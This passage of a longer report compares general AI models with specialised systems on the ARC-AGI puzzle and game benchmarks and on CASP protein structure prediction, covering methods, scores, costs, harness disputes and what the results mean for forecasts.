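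The comparison with Deep Blue no longer works. Deep Blue could only play chess, and AlphaProof needed human help to read an olympiad paper. Claude Opus 5 earned full marks on that paper with the same weights that fix software bugs, and general coding agents matched the specialists at writing Lean. One trained model now covers work that had required two systems, one for geometry and one for the rest of the olympiad, and a person to translate for both.

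## The ARC-AGI puzzle competitions

Practice on similar problems may explain much of a model's skill at mathematics. In 2019 François Chollet created a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed so that practice would help as little as possible. Most people find the puzzles easy, but specialised solvers took five years to score above 50%. General models then overtook the specialised solvers, and ARC Prize released two harder versions. The best general model now scores above 95% on all three, although critics attribute part of these scores to training on similar puzzles and to the software around the models.

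### What a task looks like

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The same rule turns every input into its output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The example below is much smaller than a real task, whose grids can be 30 cells wide. Dots are black cells and digits stand for colours.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
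. 3 .     . . .      . . .     . . .      . . 4     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .      5 . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     . 3 .      . . .     5 . .      . . 7     ? ? ?
```

After the first example, the rule could be that coloured cells move down two places, that the grid flips upside down, or that coloured cells fall to the bottom. Only the last rule fits the second example. The test has two coloured cells in one column, which neither example covers. Most people would assume that solid objects cannot pass through each other, so the 4 comes to rest on top of the 7. Psychologists call such basic assumptions core knowledge, and ARC tasks require no other knowledge.

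Memorising answers doesn't help, because every task has a different rule and ARC Prize keeps the test tasks secret. Each task also gives only two or three examples, which is too few for the way neural networks usually learn. The design is weaker against a developer who generates millions of similar puzzles and trains a model on them, since some of those puzzles will have rules close to those in the test.

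### From hand-written operations to o3

The winning program in the first public contest, held on Kaggle in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute force, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its author wrote a library of operations, such as flipping a grid, cropping it to one object or letting cells fall. The program then tried sequences of operations until one turned every example input into the right output, much as an enumerative synthesis program does. A library of 100 operations allows 100 million sequences of four. The search can't solve a task that needs an operation missing from the library, so almost all the knowledge of puzzles built into the program came from its author. Most ARC solvers worked this way for the next three years.

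Test-time training replaced this approach in 2024 and reached 53.5%. The solver starts with a neural network already trained on many puzzles and adjusts its weights on each new task before answering. In the task above, it could hide the second output and train the network to predict that output from the first example. It could also create more training data by swapping colours or rotating every grid in the task. AlphaProof similarly trained on variants of a single olympiad problem to adapt to it.

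In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at its cheaper setting and 87.5% at a setting that used 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 a task, then raised its estimate to about $200. o3 overtook the specialised systems, but OpenAI had included 75% of ARC's public training tasks in o3's training data, and the 87.5% score came from 1,024 samples per task. Still, o3 was not built for grid puzzles, and models without extended reasoning had scored very poorly on them despite years of growth in size and training data.

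### NVARC and the tiny network

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules interact or apply in several steps. People take about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested the tasks on more than 400 people without special training to make sure humans could solve all of them.

The NVARC team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that NVARC built on the previous year's winning entry and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. The team used a language model with four billion weights, tiny compared with general models, and trained it further on each test task. ARC Prize put the entry's cost at $0.20 a task.

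Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the ARC Prize award for best paper with a network nearly 600 times smaller still. It has about seven million weights and was trained only on puzzles. The network keeps a draft answer and a block of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times from the puzzle and the draft, then uses them to revise the draft, and it repeats this cycle up to 16 times. It reuses the same few layers at every step, so it gets the effect of a long calculation from very few weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize measured slightly lower scores of 40% and 6%.

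Other developers have since made small solvers even cheaper. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, with roughly the same results as the tiny recursive network. Case and Danger returned to hand-written search in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Combining AlexNot with NVARC gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than NVARC alone, so the two evidently solved somewhat different puzzles.

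A general model had beaten NVARC's score by the time ARC Prize announced the 2025 winners. The table lists scores and costs, from cheapest to most expensive. "Semi-private" tasks are hidden tasks that ARC Prize uses to test models over the internet.

| System | Kind | Tasks | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot (2026) | Hand-written search | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
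| NVARC (2025) | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Tiny recursive network (2025) | Trained only on puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 6% | About $2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | General model | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 37.6% | About $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Feb 2026) | General model | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 84.6% | About $13.60 |
| o3 preview, cheaper setting (2024) | General model | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | $20, later revised to $200 |

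Gemini 3 Deep Think cost 68 times as much per task as NVARC and solved three and a half times as large a share of the tasks, so comparing scores alone exaggerates the general model's lead. But spending does not fully explain the differences in score, since the tiny network cost nearly as much per task as Claude Opus 4.5 and did far worse.

### Different limits for contests and companies

Contest entries run on Kaggle's computers without an internet connection, because sending ARC Prize's private tasks to a company's servers could expose them. This rule excludes the leading general models, because their developers don't release the weights. Winners must also publish their solutions to collect prize money.

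The budgets are very different too. At $0.20 a task, NVARC could attempt all 240 hidden tasks for $48, whereas ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* displays results that cost up to $10,000. The contest rewards efficient methods, while the leaderboard for general models comes closer to showing what is possible with a larger budget. The scores come from different hidden tasks, so a gap of a few points between the two groups means little.

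General models kept improving, and by November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but contest entries had nearly caught up. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's entry ran offline on hidden tasks. GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% in July, so the best contest entry was only about four months behind the general models, despite running under much tighter limits.

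The winning contest score had risen by 67 points in one year. Better public models may account for some of the rise. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, scored 42.4% in August. Better methods must also have contributed, because a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, while NVARC had needed four billion weights for a lower score.

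### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains the goal or the controls. A player might press each key to see what moves, notice that one object opens a gap in a wall, and guess that the exit lies behind it. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

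ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the AI's number of actions, a, with h, the number used by a better-than-average person who finished that level on a first attempt. The AI earns (h/a)² for the level, with a small, capped bonus for beating the person. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25%. With 100 actions it would get 1%, although ARC Prize normally stops a run at five times the human number, which is 50 in this case. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and using tools don't lower the score.

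Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. An agent that finishes all five with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. An agent that solves every level inefficiently can therefore get a low score, so scores do not measure the share of games solved.

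ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The figure therefore means that every game is solvable by some people on a first attempt, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

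### The purpose-built agents

At launch, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Purpose-built agents had done better in a preview contest the previous summer. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, so it wasted fewer moves on keys and clicks that did nothing. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of every game state it had visited and scored 6.71%. Both agents relied on searching widely enough to come across a solution, rather than working out the goal as a person would.

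The comparison between 12.58% and 0.5% is rough because the preview used three hidden games and the launch tests used 55, many of them probably harder. But the result fitted the familiar pattern of specialists leading at first.

The specialist approach had changed considerably by June 2026, when Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize of the main contest with an agent called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, The Duck is a small public language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with access to a running Python session that holds the state of the game. The model writes code, for instance to measure the distance between two objects, runs it, takes an action and looks at the result. It can view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on part of it. When the record of the game becomes too long for the model to read, the program deletes the oldest messages.

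Tufa Labs found that the model performed better when it improvised than when it used hand-made tools. The gains came from using a stronger base model and giving it images. The second- and third-placed entries used another small public model, Gemma-4-31B. The third included optional components for comparing possible moves, but its best run used none of them. So the leading "purpose-built" agents of 2026 were largely small general models with light harnesses, which makes it harder to say what it would prove if a larger general model overtook them.

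### General models take the lead

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 0.5%. Scores rose faster between July and September 2026. The table shows results on the semi-private games under two setups. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

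| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December 2026 with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. The leading general models score clearly higher with the provider adapter. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 still scores higher, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores slightly lower. General models have therefore overtaken the purpose-built agents, but the margin depends on which setup counts as fair, and the Tufa Labs entry ran offline on different games.

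ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines how one of these models plays. Astra kept notes on objects, positions, rules and planned moves in a private shorthand. At its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here because it thought an AI would have to explore more before it understood a game. But once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

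Astra was much less efficient with money. Its best result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Astra's few actions are impressive by that definition, but the count excludes the experience it gained in training. Vakde similarly argues that the older ARC puzzles remain unsolved for systems that learn only from the small training set.

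### Did each version track a real advance?

ARC Prize argues that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of models that reason before answering, and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 corroborated the improvements that made coding agents useful. The argument is stronger for ARC-AGI-1. Models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026, even though they had become far larger since 2019, so scores evidently depended on something other than size. The argument for ARC-AGI-2 is weaker because scores on almost every test of reasoning and programming rose over the same period, which would have happened even if the puzzles measured a rather narrow skill.

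ARC Prize also supplied some of the best evidence against its own tests. When it ran Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code correctly. The model was unlikely to guess that 3 is green and 6 is magenta, so it had probably been trained on a good deal of ARC data. ARC Prize believes that training on ARC-like material, whether deliberate or incidental, helped leading models on both grid-based versions of the test.

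Developers can do such training without obtaining the secret tasks. They can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and learn from the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few test tasks will be unfamiliar. NVARC openly did something similar with synthetic data, so a general model prepared the same way would be partly a specialist too. A high score would still show that it could learn this family of puzzles, but not that it could learn an unrelated task from three examples.

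For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to prevent this kind of preparation by making the hidden games different from the 25 public ones. It is unclear whether developers found another way to prepare. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, 55 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it gained only six points over Sol on an index covering many kinds of work. The difference could reflect targeted training, or a threshold effect in which a model gets almost no credit for a game until it understands the rules, and then gets a lot. Either way, Astra also improved outside ARC. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of a research mathematics test and 100% on a test of software exploits.

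### The argument over the harness

In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, also deleted the oldest moves. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise long conversations. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

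Chollet replied that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. This seems a sensible compromise, because the standard harness makes models easier to compare and the adapter is closer to how people use them.

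TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the adapter scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With both models in the standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

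But TNW's headline is too strong. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings, even on the easier public games, so the adapter could not have produced 99.9% without a much better model. The adapter gives the model a usable memory, which almost any long task requires, and contains no advice about puzzles.

A harness built for particular games deserves more suspicion. Before launch, researchers at Duke University developed one while looking at three public games. In a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize has also published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Outside results like this one are convincing only if the games were hidden from the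 system's designers. By default, ARC Prize does not verify the scores developers submit to its community leaderboard.

### Trend lines across three versions

General models took about five years to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-1, sixteen months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months to come close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Three intervals are too few to show that AI will soon master any new test within weeks, and conditions changed between them. Companies focused much more on ARC after o3's result, and the first models tested on ARC-AGI-3 were far better than the first ones tested on ARC-AGI-1.

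Scores within one version are not much easier to extrapolate. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% at launch, and Claude Opus 4.8 later raised it to 1.5%. A straight line through those results would have put a perfect score many years away, but Astra came within 0.1 points of one in September. The early results are also not fully comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation changed the instructions it gave to models and did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000.

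Joining the versions into one long graph would create a different problem, because ARC Prize designs each new version around tasks that current models do badly and people do well. Scores therefore start near zero every time, and the fall from the previous version's high scores reflects the choice of tasks as well as any real weakness. Someone looking only at the launch scores would think that AI never gets closer to human ability, while the final scores alone would give the impression that it has reached that level three times.

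It is more useful to compare one model's scores on different versions of the benchmark. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Even after allowing for the harness, the model was far less skilled at the games than at the grid puzzles, which it had nearly mastered. A forecaster who treated the first score as a measure of general ability to handle new problems would have greatly overestimated the second.

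ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas rather than known ones. A low score at launch would be weak evidence against general ability, because ARC Prize again has reason to choose tasks that current models fail. The results would be more informative if ARC Prize finalised the tasks before trying any model on them, then tested the best general models and the best contest entries before their developers could prepare.

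## Protein structure prediction at CASP

General models have overtaken purpose-built agents on ARC-AGI, but specialised systems still lead at predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and it usually folds into a shape that largely determines what it does in the cell. The chain can be written as a string of text, with one letter for each kind of amino acid. A structure predictor takes that string and outputs a 3D position for every atom. Laboratories can measure the positions directly, but one protein can take them months or years.

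### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP has run every two years since 1994. Under the rules for the 2026 round, laboratories that supply a protein must keep its structure out of papers, preprints, conference materials and databases until the teams have finished predicting it. Automatic servers usually get 72 hours per protein and expert groups two weeks, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. Each team may submit up to five structures.

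The best-known score for a single chain is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the prediction over the experimental structure and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions, aligning the two separately for each distance to get the best fit. The score is the average of the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart.

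If a prediction for a protein of 100 amino acids puts 50 of them within 1 Å of their measured positions, 70 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å, its score is (50 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 77.5. A cruder prediction with 5, 20, 60 and 95 amino acids inside the same limits would score 45. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) takes 45 as the level at which a prediction has the correct overall arrangement, and 90 as a rough ceiling, because structures from two crystals of the same protein can score only about 90 when compared with each other.

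### From the early rounds to AlphaFold 2

In the early rounds, teams did well only when they could use the known structure of a similar protein as a template. Without one, their predictions were very poor. Methods that assembled structures from short fragments of known proteins later worked on some small targets. In 2004, one such prediction was within an average of 1.5 Å of the experimental structure. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* presents this result as a first.

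Results like that were exceptions. On the hardest category of targets, the best team's median GDT_TS was about 40 or lower in every round from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median over all targets was 92.4, above the rough ceiling. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the problem.

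### Inside AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for related proteins, most of them from other species, and lining up their sequences so that matching positions share a column. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction*, explain why this helps: amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. Here is a very small invented alignment:

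```
Protein 1    M  K  L  E  A  D
Protein 2    M  K  I  E  A  D
Protein 3    M  E  L  K  A  D
Protein 4    M  E  V  K  S  D
```

K and E stand for amino acids with opposite charges, so they attract each other. Wherever the second column changes from K to E, the fourth changes from E to K, which preserves the attraction. This suggests that the two positions are in contact. The third column changes independently, so it provides no such evidence. Four sequences could show this pattern by chance, but the same pattern across hundreds of sequences is fairly reliable evidence of contact.

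The rest of the system works as follows:

1. AlphaFold 2 sets up a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain. Each entry is a list of numbers that comes to represent how the two are placed relative to each other.
2. A module called the Evoformer passes information back and forth between the alignment and the table. It also updates each pair using third amino acids. If A is within 5 Å of B, and B is within 5 Å of C, then A and C can be at most 10 Å apart, so the entry for A and C should take account of the other two. The Evoformer has 48 layers of this kind.
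3. The structure module turns the table into positions. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid piece that it can move and rotate, and it predicts the angles of the side chains. Its calculations give the same shape however the protein is turned in space.
4. The system feeds its result back to the start and repeats the process three times, correcting errors on each pass.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 experimental structures. An early version predicted structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and DeepMind added the confident predictions to the training data. DeepMind also trained the network to fill in letters hidden in the alignments, much as language models learn to fill in missing words.

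| Part | Knowledge of proteins or geometry | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Evolution keeps touching amino acids compatible | – |
| Evoformer | Distances in space must be consistent | Attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words |
| Structure module | Rigid backbone pieces, known bond lengths, indifference to rotation | Attention |
| Training | Decades of laboratory results | Hidden letters, learning from its own predictions, repeated passes |

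People cite AlphaFold 2 on both sides of the argument about Sutton's Bitter Lesson because it combined learning with biological knowledge. The network learned how an alignment of related protein sequences relates to a protein's shape, which replaced energy formulas that specialists had refined for decades. But the designers drew on biology when they chose to give it an alignment. DeepMind found that accuracy dropped considerably for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

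AlphaFold 2 depended more on experimental data than on computation. The final training run used 128 processor cores for about 11 days, very roughly a hundredth of the computation behind GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in the same year. Many universities could have paid for that run, though not for all the experiments that preceded it. The experimental data cost far more. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, the archive represents about $17 billion of laboratory work. By Brooks's standard, which counts everything a solution required, AlphaFold 2 contains a great deal of human effort.

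### What AlphaFold 3 removed

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped much of the built-in chemistry. It replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step, as image generators do with pixels. This change removed the rigid pieces, the side-chain angles and the special treatment of rotation. DeepMind instead rotated the training examples at random so that the network would learn that orientation does not matter. AlphaFold 3 does less processing of the alignment but still uses one, and it keeps the table of amino acid pairs, updating each pair using the pairs that its two members form with a third amino acid.

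The change let one network handle DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, which are not made of amino acids and so did not fit the old design. However, the diffusion model sometimes produced a neat structure for parts of a protein that are floppy. DeepMind reduced this problem by also training the model on predictions from the previous generation of AlphaFold, which represented such parts as loose ribbons.

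The gain in accuracy on single proteins was small. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, reports that a server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median GDT_TS as AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 had a better average because it made fewer bad errors, and it scored more than ten points higher on seven targets. Removing the chemistry therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy, which modestly supports Sutton, although AlphaFold 3 still used evolutionary information.

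### Folding without an alignment

Meta released ESMFold in 2022 to predict protein structures without an alignment. It uses a protein language model, a network trained to fill in hidden amino acids in tens of millions of sequences. To do this well, the network has to learn which positions change together, so it learns much of what an alignment would show. ESMFold can therefore work from a single sequence, and it is much faster than AlphaFold 2 because it skips the database search. It still builds on AlphaFold 2, however. The part that produces the structure is a simplified version of AlphaFold 2's, and Meta trained it partly on millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions.

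The 2022 round of CASP tested the approach blind. Simpkin and colleagues ranked the best entry based only on a protein language model 74th of 118. Such models fell further behind on proteins with fewer known relatives, probably because those proteins also have few relatives in the models' training data. Supporters had expected the models to do relatively well on these proteins, whose alignments contain few sequences.

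SimpleFold, which Apple published in 2025, simplifies the other half of the system. It replaces the table of pairs and the updates through third amino acids with standard transformer blocks of the kind found in language models, trained by a method related to diffusion. It still takes its input from Meta's protein language model, and most of its training examples were predictions by earlier programs.

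In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared these designs on 155 protein domains from the 2024 round. OpenDDE, a newer predictor of the same broad type as AlphaFold 3, ran both with and without an alignment. The table uses TM-score, which serves a similar purpose to GDT_TS and ranges from 0 to 1. Two structures with a score above about 0.5 usually have the same fold. The last column covers the 70 domains with no close relative among about 667,000 known or predicted structures.

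| System | Alignment | All domains | No close relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | Yes | 0.872 | 0.815 |
| ESMFold | No | 0.762 | 0.670 |
| SimpleFold (3 billion weights) | No | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| OpenDDE | No | 0.368 | 0.366 |

Without an alignment, OpenDDE lost more than half its score, although its developers presumably did not design it to run that way. ESMFold closed nearly four fifths of that gap, so a language model can replace most of what an alignment provides. The remaining gap was larger for unfamiliar proteins, as in the blind test. SimpleFold did worse than ESMFold here but better on a third set of 200 proteins, most of which had close relatives among the known structures. Plain transformer blocks may therefore depend more on training on similar proteins. None of these results came from a blind test, because the experimental structures were already public when Liu and colleagues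 ran their comparison.

In May 2026 the American research institute Biohub released ESMFold2, based on a language model trained on billions of proteins. Biohub says it beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together, including how antibodies attach to their targets. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports reservations from outside scientists. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wants to know how it performs on proteins very different from known ones, a weakness of the first ESMFold. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT was impressed but not very surprised, because other recent systems had made similar gains, including some that Biohub had not compared directly with ESMFold2.

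ESMFold2 is also a specialist, because its language model was trained on protein sequences. If it won, that would show that a more general method, with more data and less built-in biology, had produced the better specialist.

### Specialists built on AlphaFold

DeepMind did not enter the 2022 round, but AlphaFold 2 still dominated because most leading teams had built their systems around it. The best entry entirely independent of AlphaFold 2 came 28th. Teams improved on the standard version mainly by finding better alignments. A few groups made good predictions for a small aphid protein with no relatives in the main databases, apparently because they had found related sequences in a paper's supplementary material or in databases that others had not searched.

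The 2024 round, CASP16, was similar. The leading entry on single proteins, Yang-Server, put most of its effort into alignments. It averaged a GDT_TS of 87.6, according to CASP's *groups analysis*, and the fourth-placed server, from Wei Zheng's group, averaged 87.1. Other teams generated many candidate structures. Cheng's *Improving AlphaFold2/3-based Protein Complex Structure Prediction with MULTICOM4* describes a system that prepared 50 to 70 alignments, generated between about 1,000 and 70,000 structures with AlphaFold 2 and then ranked them. AlphaCode had used the same strategy on programming problems.

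As with o1-ioi, extra candidates help only if the system can identify the good ones. During CASP16, one group gave every team about 8,000 ready-made structures for many of the targets. This helped some weaker teams but generally did not improve the best predictions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates were better than any outside method for picking the most accurate structure of a single protein.

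Scores for single proteins hardly moved between 2022 and 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the experiments, not to a failure of the methods, since most predictions already agree with the laboratory structure about as well as they can. Of the 21 targets on which even the best prediction scored below 90, all but three came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids. The other categories had more room for improvement:

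| Task | Result at CASP16 |
|---|---|
| Several proteins fitted together | Contact score of about 0.8 out of 1, with antibodies the hardest |
| RNA | Poor without a template, and deep learning no better than older methods |
| Drug-like molecules attached to proteins | AlphaFold 3 typically about 1 Å off, but predictions of how tightly they bind were poor |
| Molecules with several shapes | Accurate structures of previously unknown shapes for one target in ten |

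In two of these categories, the best results came from reintroducing traditional methods. The most successful antibody team combined AlphaFold with a physics-based program for fitting molecules together, and the leading RNA team also used a hybrid method. These results run against the expectation that built-in knowledge would keep shrinking. However, Sutton's argument is about the long run, and both tasks have little data. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 new RNA-only structures in 2024.

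### CASP17 and EnsembleFold

The CASP17 organisers asked laboratories for harder targets, advising as a rule of thumb that a protein is probably not difficult enough if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. Average scores from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not comparable, as with successive versions of ARC-AGI, but rankings within a round are still meaningful. CASP lists 269 registered groups, 74 of them automatic servers.

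EnsembleFold, from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, gathers extra evolutionary information and runs several prediction engines in parallel. It then evaluates and chooses among the candidate structures. Mao and Yang report that it came first on single proteins, in the combined score and in overall accuracy. It also ranked first on antibody and related immune complexes, protein complexes in general, and predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains. For complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA, it ranked first only among the servers.

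EnsembleFold is specialised in nearly every respect. According to Nankai University (2025), Zheng, who leads the project with Meng Xiangfei of the supercomputing centre, had previously developed D-I-TASSER, which combines deep learning with statistical energy functions. An earlier program, also called EnsembleFold, took part in CASP16, where it predicted proteins with several shapes. *EnsembleFold*, Zheng's presentation on that entry, lists confidence scores too insensitive to pick the right shape among its problems. Better shape selection may be one of the changes made by 2026, since the team also came first at estimating the accuracy of structures in three sets of models. The team does not say in its account how much each engine contributed or how far the result depended on Tianjin's supercomputer.

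A language-model agent may have taken part in CASP17. The server list includes MULTICOM_Agent, which submitted structures according to CASP's *Summary of prediction receiving status for servers at Prediction Center*. Neither source describes the server's method, and a program can be called an agent without containing a language model. Mao and Yang credit the first places they report to EnsembleFold, so there is no sign that a general model won those categories.

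### The end of the AlphaFold team

DeepMind dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team in 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that other members moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery. DeepMind says many of these moves happened more than a year earlier. The database of over 200 million predicted structures remains public.

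Moult told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising". He thinks DeepMind picked protein folding because it offered a clear test of success, then looked for another mission once it had passed. He distinguishes that test from structural biology as a whole. Many proteins work as parts of larger machinery and switch between shapes, and the CASP16 results support his point that researchers still struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to the proteins.

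The break-up is not evidence that specialised systems are obsolete. Outside teams had already reproduced and extended AlphaFold, and specialists won in Rome a few months later. One researcher's move to a company that builds general models is also weak evidence about which approach will win.

### What AlphaFold 2 meant for forecasts in 2020

In 2020 there was a reasonable case for treating AlphaFold 2 as a sign that transformative AI was closer. Researchers had worked on protein structure prediction for about fifty years, and one company's team had largely solved it within a few years of starting. The system used attention, which was also behind the progress in language models. If a small group could do this for proteins, others might do it for materials, weather or drug design, and many such successes could together have a large economic effect without any general model.

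The case against treating AlphaFold 2 as evidence of general AI progress was that protein structure prediction had unusual advantages. Most targets had a single well-defined answer, there was a trusted blind test, and laboratories had been adding results to an archive since 1971. Few scientific problems have all of these advantages, and hardly any paid work does. AlphaFold 2, like Deep Blue, could also perform only one task.

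The second view has held up better as an account of AlphaFold itself. The method spread quickly to complexes of several proteins, where the biology is similar and data exist, and accuracy there rose sharply in 2022. It had less success with RNA, a related problem studied in the same laboratories. Four years after AlphaFold's success with proteins, deep learning still had no advantage over older methods for predicting RNA structure. Success that did not transfer even to RNA could hardly have been a measure of progress towards general ability.

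General AI advanced faster after 2020 than most people had expected, mainly through language models. Someone who shortened their timelines for general AI because of AlphaFold 2 would have moved in the right direction for a poor reason. GPT-3 was the better evidence that year. Transformative AI could also come from many specialised systems, and the protein case suggests that the supply of data limits how fast this could happen. Protein researchers already had nearly fifty years of measurements when the learning methods arrived. Most fields would have to start collecting theirs now, although AI could make the collecting cheaper.

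## General language models on protein tasks in 2026

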